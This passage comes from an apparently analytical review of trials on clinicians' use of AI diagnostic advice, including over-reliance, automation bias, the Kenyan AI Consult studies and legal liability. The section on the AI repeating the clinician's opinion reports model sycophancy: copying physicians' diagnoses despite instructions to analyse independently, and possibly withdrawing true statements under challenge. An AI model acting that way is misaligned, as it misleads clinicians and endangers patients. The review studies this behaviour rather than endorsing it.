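Both arms scored significantly higher than physicians with conventional resources, whose 75% comes from the first answers in the second-opinion arm. The rise from 75% to 82% in that arm is therefore a before-and-after comparison, and some of it may come from thinking about the case again. The same doubt applies to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 physicians answered the same 40 cases twice in one day, first without a model's help and then with it. The first-opinion arm gives a cleaner comparison, because its 85% comes from different physicians who saw each case once.

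The 3-point difference between the two arms could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The first-opinion arm scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the investigators call clinically actionable decisions. The p-value of 0.026 for this result is probably too low, because it comes from a t-test that treats several answers by one physician as independent.

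In the second-opinion arm, investigators could also see what each physician changed. Scores for the actionable decisions rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. Physicians had started with a perfect score in 61 cases, so they improved in about six in ten of the 85 cases where they could. Gains totaled 102 points and losses 13. By this rough measure, the physicians were much more willing to accept corrections than the dermatologists, who corrected one in ten of their mistakes when the AI was right.

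*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, attributes the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design rather than to a more capable model. This is plausible, but the new trial had no group using ordinary GPT-4, so the comparison is between two separate trials. The participants also differed, with about 8% never having used generative AI, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

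### When the AI repeats the clinician's opinion

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed. To check this, Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each arm, with the same written cases in both samples. They compared the AI's output in both samples with the first diagnoses of physicians in the second-opinion arm. The model had received those diagnoses only in the second-opinion arm.

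The model listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases (1 of 29) when it had not received them and in 48% (14 of 29) when it had. Complete overlap in recommended next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

The system prompt told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. But a language model generates its answer from all the text it receives, and an instruction to ignore some of that text does not remove it. Everett and colleagues connect the overlap with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to produce answers that please the user. One suspected cause is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers, since people may give higher ratings to answers that match their own views.

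The investigators planned this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample is small, but the difference in diagnoses is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse, because the model listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two. However, the 87% score for the AI alone comes from the first-opinion arm, and the investigators did not score the advice that physicians in the second-opinion arm received.

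In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the clinician was right on 70 and the AI on 85, and they disagreed on 35. Suppose the clinician types in her answer first, and the AI copies it on 14 of those 35 questions. The AI would otherwise have been right on 10 of the 14, and the clinician was right on the other 4.

| Measure | Independent AI | AI that sometimes repeats the clinician's answer |
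|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the AI | 85 | 79 |
| Cases where the clinician's first answer matches the AI's | 65 | 79 |
| Share of those matching answers that are right | 92% (60 of 65) | 81% (64 of 79) |
| Cases where both are wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Highest possible score of the pair | 95 | 85 |

The two agree more often, but their agreement is now weaker evidence that the answer is right. A clinician who treats agreement as confirmation will feel reassured in 10 more cases where she is wrong. She also loses the chance to be corrected in those cases, so the highest possible score falls.

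RAIR would not reflect this loss, because it excludes those 10 cases, in which the AI is no longer right. If the clinician accepted all 15 corrections that the AI still offered, her RAIR would be 100%, even though an independent AI would have offered 25.

### Keeping the opinions independent

Investigators can keep the AI's opinion independent by generating it from the case alone and storing it before the clinician's answer enters the conversation. The software can then start a second conversation to compare the two opinions. To study ordinary conversations, investigators can run each case again in the background without the clinician's opinion and measure how much the AI's answer changes.

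The clinician's opinion also needs protection, because she can't give an independent answer after reading the AI's. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive when it comes first, which may be useful in a clinic if the advice is good. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic support in which early suggestions made physicians more accurate, while suggestions made after they had formed a hypothesis helped little. But to measure influence in both directions, investigators need the clinician and the AI to answer separately before either receives the other's opinion.

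Bentegeac and colleagues used a design close to this one in their trial of difficult kidney cases. They recruited 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. The 53 in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and then answered again. They could not question the model, so their opinions could not influence its suggestion.

Participants corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases where they were first wrong and GPT-5 was right, a RAIR of 47.8%. The paper reports that only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after wrong advice. But the AI group gave only about 69 right first answers in total, so the 69 seems to include cases where the advice was right. The RSR counts only cases with wrong advice, so it could be noticeably lower than the 98.5% that 1 in 69 suggests.

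The trial also shows how much clinicians' first answers can differ from the answers they would give without AI. Participants could list up to three diagnoses. In the AI group, the lists included the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases before the suggestion and 57.5% after it, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. Participants who knew that a suggestion was coming may have put less effort into their first answers, although chance could account for some of the gap. The 32-point rise within the AI group therefore probably overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a better estimate. Everett and colleagues may have had less of this problem, because the first answers of physicians in their study scored about as well as the answers of physicians without AI in the 2024 trial.

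### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Language models can present wrong answers in the same confident prose as correct ones. Sánchez suggests that this could strengthen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would require giving clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in fluent and in plain form.

A trial in Pakistan tested whether AI training protects physicians from wrong advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians,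 the investigators had planted errors, like those in the mammogram experiments, in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians who were offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who were offered some wrong ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on them averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

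As in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, no group worked without the AI, so some of the 14 points may come from the physicians not receiving help rather than from the errors harming their performance. There was also no untrained group, so the training may have reduced over-reliance without eliminating it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, describes a possible remedy for automation bias. Investigators tell physicians how accurate the model generally is and add a colour-coded confidence signal to each case. The accuracy information could help physicians decide how much to defer to the model overall. The confidence signal could help them decide when to defer, unless it also shows high confidence when the model is wrong.

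### Explanation formats

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can also explain its diagnosis in words. Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of the explanation matters. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the other three saw different kinds of output from GPT-4 but could not ask it questions.

| Output shown | Accuracy of GPT-4's diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
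|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw little or no explanation.

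Each prompt also led GPT-4 to somewhat different diagnoses, and radiologists who saw the reasoning were shown more correct ones. In cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. Excluding the other cases may have removed those where the format mattered most. An analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

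The result for lists is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. This would be over-reliance, but a RAIR or RSR based on the top diagnosis could miss it, since a physician may reject the first diagnosis and still choose another wrong one from the list. However, the radiologists gave no initial answers, and each format was wrong on only four to seven cases, which partly differed between formats. The wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more convincing than those in the other formats.

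In the haematology study, Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model's reasoning would counteract misleading output. They detected no such effect, but the confidence intervals were extremely wide.

### An assistant that listens

A doctor may influence an AI without telling it her opinion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that follows a spoken consultation and displays possible diagnoses and further questions. It was built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o, and the investigators randomly chose which consultations had the assistant.

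The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They had no other diagnostic aids in either condition, so the gain might be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

To look for over-reliance, the investigators also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched them in 55.8% of consultations with visible suggestions and 38.8% of those with hidden ones. This suggests that seeing wrong suggestions led doctors to adopt some of them, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19).

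The hidden suggestions are a good substitute for a first answer. Without them, investigators might have attributed the whole 55.8% to over-reliance, although doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing the suggestions. Using hidden suggestions also avoids the problem of participants saving their effort for the second answer.

But the assistant's opinion was not independent, because it relied only on a conversation that the doctor led. A doctor who suspects asthma may ask about wheezing and never about leg pain. The assistant then receives a history that fits asthma and may suggest it too. This could explain some of the shared mistakes in the unassisted consultations. In the assisted ones, the displayed questions could also change what the doctor asked, and therefore the assistant's later suggestions. To measure the doctor's influence, investigators could give the assistant the full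 written case afterwards and see whether its diagnosis changed.

### Errors that users notice

Users can also check a model's output and report its errors. O'Sullivan and colleagues asked nine general cardiologists to assess the past records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient's records, and one of them could also read an assessment by AMIE, an experimental system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and discuss the case with it.

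Subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' written assessments without knowing which one was written with AMIE's help. They preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. The assisted assessments left out important content less often, but the subspecialists criticised some for excessive detail.

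The general cardiologists, not the subspecialists, reported the errors in AMIE's output. They noted a clinically significant hallucination, meaning a statement without support in the patient's records, for 6.5% of patients. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that did not appear in the scan report. The cardiologists could report only the hallucinations they noticed, so 6.5% is probably an underestimate. The share they caught is unknown, although O'Sullivan and colleagues take the results as reassurance that cardiologists usually identify hallucinations. To estimate that share, independent reviewers would have to check all of AMIE's output, including its answers in the conversations, against the records.

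When a cardiologist questioned the invented abnormality, AMIE withdrew it. This is useful, but a sycophantic model might also withdraw a true statement when a cardiologist wrongly objects to it. Investigators could test for this by challenging true and false statements in the same words and comparing how often the model withdraws each kind.

### What to log

OpenAI and Google have since released successors to the models in all these trials. A newer model may make fewer mistakes and may be more or less likely to repeat a user's opinion, so the rates in these studies may not apply to it. Researchers can repeat a comparison with a newer model only if the original investigators recorded what users and the model exchanged.

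| Record | What to save | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything the user typed, pasted or said, the system prompt and the exact version of the model | Whether the clinician's opinion reached the model before it answered |
| Answers shown | The full text of every answer, in order, and which parts the user opened | What advice the clinician had when she decided |
| First opinion | The clinician's diagnosis or plan, and her confidence in it, before she saw any AI output | Whether she changed her mind |
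| Final opinion | Her final diagnosis or plan and her reason for any change | Whether the change was for better or worse |
| Time spent | Separate times for the first answer, reading the advice and revising | Whether she worked on the case before seeing the advice, and how long she considered it |

Because Everett and colleagues kept the transcripts, they could detect departures from the procedure as well as the overlap in diagnoses. Six physicians departed from it in at least one case, for example by leaving out their own answers, and in 10% of second-opinion cases the model did not display the promised comparison of the two analyses. The transcripts also show that the number of messages is a poor measure of influence. Of the 43 physicians in the second-opinion arm, 14 wrote nothing to the AI beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading its response.

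Total time per case is less informative than separate times for working out an answer and reading the advice. Physicians in the second-opinion arm averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the first-opinion arm, a difference that could be due to chance, and these totals don't show how long each activity took. In the kidney trial, separate times might have shown whether participants in the AI group had rushed their first answers.

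Even with a complete log, investigators need to decide in advance which of the model's answers counts as the advice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia and enters this with the case, and the model puts pneumonia at the top of its list. She then remembers that the patient has a swollen leg, adds this and asks about a blood clot in the lung. The model now puts the clot first, and she changes her diagnosis. She would be counted as rejecting the advice if investigators used the model's first answer, but as following it if they used the last. They could see from the log that she raised the clot herself. They could also have the model answer the case in the background, without her opinion, to see whether it might have suggested a clot earlier if she hadn't mentioned pneumonia.

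## Live clinics: use, non-use and reasons for following advice

In an experiment, investigators choose the cases and make sure that clinicians receive the advice. In a clinic, a doctor may never open the software, may read its advice after the patient has left, or may follow it because a manager tracks how often she does. Her decision also affects a patient's health, which can change what she decides.

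In a radiotherapy study by McIntosh and colleagues (2021), doctors preferred a machine-learning model's plans less often when their choice would decide a patient's treatment. For each of 100 men with prostate cancer, they compared the model's radiation plan with one made by a person, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's plan 83% of the time for 50 past patients and 61% of the time for 50 new patients, who would receive the chosen plan. They found the model's plans acceptable about as often in both groups (92% and 86%). Distrust of AI can't easily explain the drop in preference, because the doctors didn't know which plan was the model's. They may have compared the plans more carefully when a patient was waiting, or the two groups of patients may have differed.

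### Two Kenyan studies of one tool

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians use AI advice in practice comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o and warns them about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomized trial that began four days after that comparison ended.

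Both studies tested version 2 of AI Consult, and Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in the earlier study "almost identical" to theirs. The studies differed more in how Penda introduced the tool and what the investigators measured.

| | Study published in 2025 | Trial published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
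| Patient visits compared | About 39,600 | 9,347 |
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching, peer champions and individual scores | No added incentives |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main funder | OpenAI, whose staff helped write the paper | Gates Foundation |

Both studies randomized clinicians rather than patients, so each clinician either had the tool throughout each study or did not have it at all. If the second randomization moved some clinicians from the earlier AI group into the trial's control arm, they would have kept what they had learned from AI Consult, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

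### How the alerts reached clinicians

The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Version 2 runs automatically each time a clinician finishes filling in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means the model has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

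The check was difficult to time. Penda first ran it when the patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, which was awkward to take back. Even with the later design, some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A red alert about that medicine came too late to be useful, but the software recorded only that the clinician had not acted on it.

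Penda tracked responses with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. Changing a decision triggers a new check, so the result will usually turn yellow or green once the clinician has fixed the problem. According to Korom and colleagues, a visit may be left in red because the clinician did not see the alert, dismissed it without reading it, or read it and disagreed.

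AI Consult also ran during the control group's visits, recording its alerts without showing them, much as the assistant for Spanish family doctors had done in unassisted consultations. At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made very little difference. Penda then made the software faster, adjusted the alert thresholds and began coaching clinicians. The rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at 40%.

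Penda also sent each clinician in the AI group her left-in-red rate and a comparison with her colleagues' rates. That gave clinicians a reason to follow the advice whether or not they believed it. It could also have made the rate a less reliable measure, because the model reads only the notes. A clinician can clear an alert about a missing temperature by taking the patient's temperature or by typing in a plausible number. Either would improve her rate, though the paper has no evidence that anyone made up a number.

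### Rating the errors

To find out whether care had improved, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, review the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians, who did not know that the study involved an AI, rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. The investigators counted a rating of 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) |
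|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, they imply that the physicians found errors in diagnosis in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and errors in treatment in about 49% with the tool and 57% without it.

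Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, corrected for chance). This probably didn't create the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which clinicians had the AI. A more serious problem is that they judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down missing details, and the largest reduction was in history-taking errors. A clinician who always asked about allergies but seldom recorded the answer would seem more careful once the tool prompted her to write it down. Better notes don't so easily explain why clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicine less often.

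The investigators also had two OpenAI models rate the notes, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of about 19% and 21%. But OpenAI also made GPT-4o, and its models may share standards for what a good note contains, so the physicians' ratings are better evidence.

### Why patients did not clearly do better

In the later trial, treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and an expert panel of doctors then decided which events counted as treatment failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had the AI.

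Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment.

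The comparison needed adjustment because the clinics contributed different proportions of patients to the two arms. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, while another supplied 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to return, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. Even after adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

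In the trial, AI Consult improved the diagnoses that clinicians wrote down but did not reduce treatment failure. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), with a similar odds ratio for the treatment plan. The tool made no detectable difference for most of the conditions tracked separately. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for those without it, and about three quarters of feverish patients received antibiotics in both arms. The exception was type 2 diabetes, where clinicians with the tool classified significantly fewer patients as at risk (50%, compared with 54%). The investigators suggest that the model had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes, but they did not correct for multiple comparisons, so chance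 is another possible explanation.

Better decisions could easily fail to produce a detectable fall in treatment failures. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks, including many who receive the wrong treatment. In the earlier study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. Suppose one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure within 14 days. Preventing 72 errors would then prevent 1.4 failures, and the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial would need nearly 300,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting that, even before accounting for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a much larger fall, from 2% to 1%.

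Fourteen days is also too short for many benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer at Penda who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with her decision to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. If that had happened, the child might well have seemed no worse two weeks later, and the trial would have recorded no treatment failure. But she is recalling what she would have done, and nobody recorded her plan before the alert.

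Hospital admissions and deaths would be more convincing outcomes, but only 31 patients in the main analysis were admitted or died. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, about as many as took part in the MASAI screening trial.

### Following part of an alert

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They then judged whether the clinician had followed the advice and whether that decision was justified.

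| What the clinician did | Number of alerts | Decisions the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Clinicians followed the advice in 20% or 77% of cases, depending on whether partial adherence counts. Sepsis physicians who followed only part of a recommendation may sometimes have improved on it, but this panel thought that Penda's clinicians rarely did. Incomplete adherence may therefore be another reason why the tool had little measurable effect on patients.

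The panel may have been too harsh. Its members read the model's advice as well as the notes, so the advice could have influenced their opinion of the right treatment. They also couldn't see reasons that the clinician hadn't written down. If she skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, her decision would look unjustified unless she had recorded the reason.

The earlier study gives this doubt some support. Its raters, who never saw the alerts, found no meaningful treatment error in 32% of visits where the last treatment check was red. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the raters answered different questions about different visits. But a gap this large is a reason to have some reviewers judge the clinician's decision without seeing the AI's advice.

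Those raters also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the last treatment check was green, meaning that the AI and the clinician agreed on the plan. For the choice of tests, the colour had no detectable relation to the error rate. Studies that review only the alerts miss errors in visits with a green check, where the tick may have reassured a clinician who was wrong.

### Learning curves

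At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group over the study, but stayed at 45–50% in the control group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some problems before an alert appeared. The same pattern held for the history alone, which comes early in a visit, so earlier alerts in the same visit can't explain all of the fall.

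This curve may mean that clinicians became better at examining and treating patients, or that they learned to write notes the model wouldn't flag. To tell these apart, investigators could hide the alerts for a few randomly chosen weeks and have independent doctors examine some of the same patients. Hiding the alerts would also show whether clinicians kept their skills without the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that prolonged reliance on the tool could erode those skills.

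Clinicians learned at very different rates. Among those who left the fewest alerts unresolved, at the 10th percentile, the left-in-red rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, it began to rise again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had lost interest. The average alone would not have shown this rise, because it improved throughout the period.

The tool also reduced treatment and diagnostic errors more after the first month than during it. The reduction rose from 4.3% to 12.7% for treatment errors and from 6.4% to 16.0% for diagnostic errors. The investigators take this as evidence that coaching helped. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and the reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller. Penda was also improving the software during the first month, while coaching increased and clinicians gained experience,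 so the study can't separate the effects of the three.

Under DECIDE-AI, investigators should report both learning curves and any changes to the AI. At Penda, each is hard to interpret without the other. To separate them, investigators could introduce the tool to different groups of clinicians at different times. On any date, all the groups would use the same version but have different amounts of experience with it.

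### Use that fell during a shift

A clinician's response to the same tool can change from hour to hour. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a system of several language models that advises emergency doctors. The investigators followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel units of one emergency department, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

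Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Within shifts, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour at work (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Suppose a doctor opens it for 60% of patients in her first hour (odds of 1.5). If the odds fall by the same proportion every hour, she will open it for 52% of patients an hour later (odds of 1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08) and for about 13% after seven hours (odds of about 0.15).

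Differences between doctors are unlikely to explain the whole decline, because every doctor who works an eighth hour has also worked the first. Individual doctors apparently used the system less as the day went on. A study that reported only each doctor's average rate of use would miss this change, as would an experiment that tested each doctor for an hour in a quiet room.

Yesil blames fatigue, but his figures don't establish the cause. Doctors may have been busier late in their shifts, or may have spent more of that time on patients whose treatment they had already planned. They may also have learned early in the day that the advice for routine patients contained nothing new. Doctors were much more likely to use the system for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), which suggests that they opened it when they thought it would be useful. To test the fatigue explanation, investigators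 would need to compare similar new patients at different hours and account for how crowded the department was.

Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.077). According to Technion UK (2026), the developers of a system with the same name at Rambam hospital in Haifa say it cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Those claims may cover a different period and different patients. The controlled comparison is better evidence, but it isn't strong, because each group had only one unit and any difference between the units in staffing or patients could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

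### What usage logs leave out

Software can automatically record when a clinician opened the advice, how long it stayed on the screen and what she ordered afterwards. Such logs cover thousands of patients at little cost, but they don't show what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. At Penda, the software also saved what the clinician had written when an alert was triggered, which gives partial evidence of her earlier thinking. If she entered an antibiotic, received a red alert and removed it, she probably changed her mind. But she may not have finished thinking when the check ran, and by the second or third check her notes may already reflect the model's earlier advice.

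When clinicians decide whether to ask for advice, as the emergency doctors did, the logs cover a selected group of patients. Clinicians may open the tool mainly when they are unsure, which would make them look easy to persuade, or mainly when they have time, which would make them look more careful than they are in a crowded department.

A lack of response is even harder to interpret. A doctor who closes the advice and orders nothing new may have agreed with it, rejected it or forgotten it. Some software therefore asks clinicians why they overrode an alert. But a busy clinician who must choose from a menu before continuing has a strong incentive to click the quickest option. She may also choose "not appropriate for this patient" to avoid admitting that she didn't read the advice, especially if her manager can see the answer.

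Penda learned why clinicians left alerts unresolved by going to the clinics and watching them work. The software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so its advice arrived after the decision, a problem that testing before the launch had not revealed. Conversations with clinicians revealed the related problem of notes written after the patient had left. Both problems would have appeared in the logs as ignored alerts, so a manager who relied on the logs might have sent the clinicians for more training instead of having the software repaired.

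Investigators can combine logs with observation. They could use the logs to find overrides, then interview clinicians about a random sample of them on the same day, with a promise that managers won't see the answers. A random sample matters because clinicians are likely to remember best the overrides where they turned out to be right.

### Which patients to count

Investigators can compare all eligible patients, or only those for whom clinicians used the AI. The second comparison can show an effect where there is none, although it seems more relevant to whether the advice works.

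Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a useless AI, and they see 300 difficult patients and 700 simple ones. The doctors make mistakes with 30% of the difficult patients and 10% of the simple ones. They open the AI for 200 of the difficult patients and 100 of the simple ones.

| | Difficult patients | Simple patients | Mistakes | Rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI opened | 200 | 100 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 23% |
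| AI not opened | 100 | 600 | 30 + 60 = 90 | 13% |

The AI seems to cause mistakes only because doctors opened it for harder cases. If they had opened it mainly for simple cases, it would have seemed to prevent mistakes. Statistical adjustment helps only if the records show which patients were difficult, and records rarely include the doctor's own uncertainty.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem by comparing all patients whose clinicians were assigned the AI with all patients whose clinicians were not, regardless of use. A hospital can use the result to predict what will happen if it buys the software. The result depends partly on how often clinicians use the AI. If they open it in 30% of cases and it prevents mistakes in 5% of those, it will prevent mistakes in 1.5% of all cases.

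An investigator can reverse this calculation and divide 1.5 by 0.30 to estimate the effect where doctors used the AI. But the division is valid only if having the AI makes no difference to the other 70% of patients. This assumption can fail. At Penda, clinicians seem to have applied what they learned from some alerts to visits that had none.

Because alerts in the control group were hidden, Korom and colleagues could also compare only the visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, visible or hidden. Among these visits, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower in the AI group, about twice the reduction across all visits. This is better than comparing used with unused advice, because the same alert would have appeared in the control visits. But clinicians in the AI group had learned to avoid some red alerts, so the visits that still produced them may have been unusually difficult or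 handled by clinicians who had learned little. The all-visits figure isn't affected by this problem, because it includes visits whether or not they produced a red alert.

A "per-protocol" analysis includes only patients treated as the protocol intended, which in the Kenyan trial meant treated by a clinician from the correct arm. The analysis kept patients whose clinicians ignored every alert, so it doesn't show whether the tool did more for patients whose clinicians followed its advice. It differed from the intention-to-treat analysis by only 33 patients out of more than 9,000, and both gave an odds ratio of 0.77.

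### Blame as a reason to agree

Clinicians may also follow advice because they fear being blamed for rejecting it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on an experiment in which mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan, with serious harm to the patient. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had also missed it.

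By November, the experiment had already appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* (2025). Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports more than 1,300 participants. In it, Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, suggests that missing an abnormality that an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

These results give a radiologist an incentive to agree with the AI. Jurors are more forgiving if she and the AI both miss a bleed than if she alone misses it. When the AI flags something she considers harmless, ordering another scan protects her, while overruling the AI creates a record that a lawyer can use. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that this will lead to more unnecessary scans. The log looks the same whether a radiologist orders a scan for legal protection or because the AI convinced her.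 To distinguish the two, an investigator could ask her privately how likely she thinks the abnormality is, since a legal motive would change her decision but not her estimate.

Jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. If an AI flags many healthy scans, a radiologist has good reason to dismiss some of its warnings, and telling jurors the error rate lets them see this.

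The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 participants again judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care when she had read the scan once, with the AI's output available, compared with 53% when she had first read it alone and then again with the AI's output. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the difference comes from how careful the process looked.

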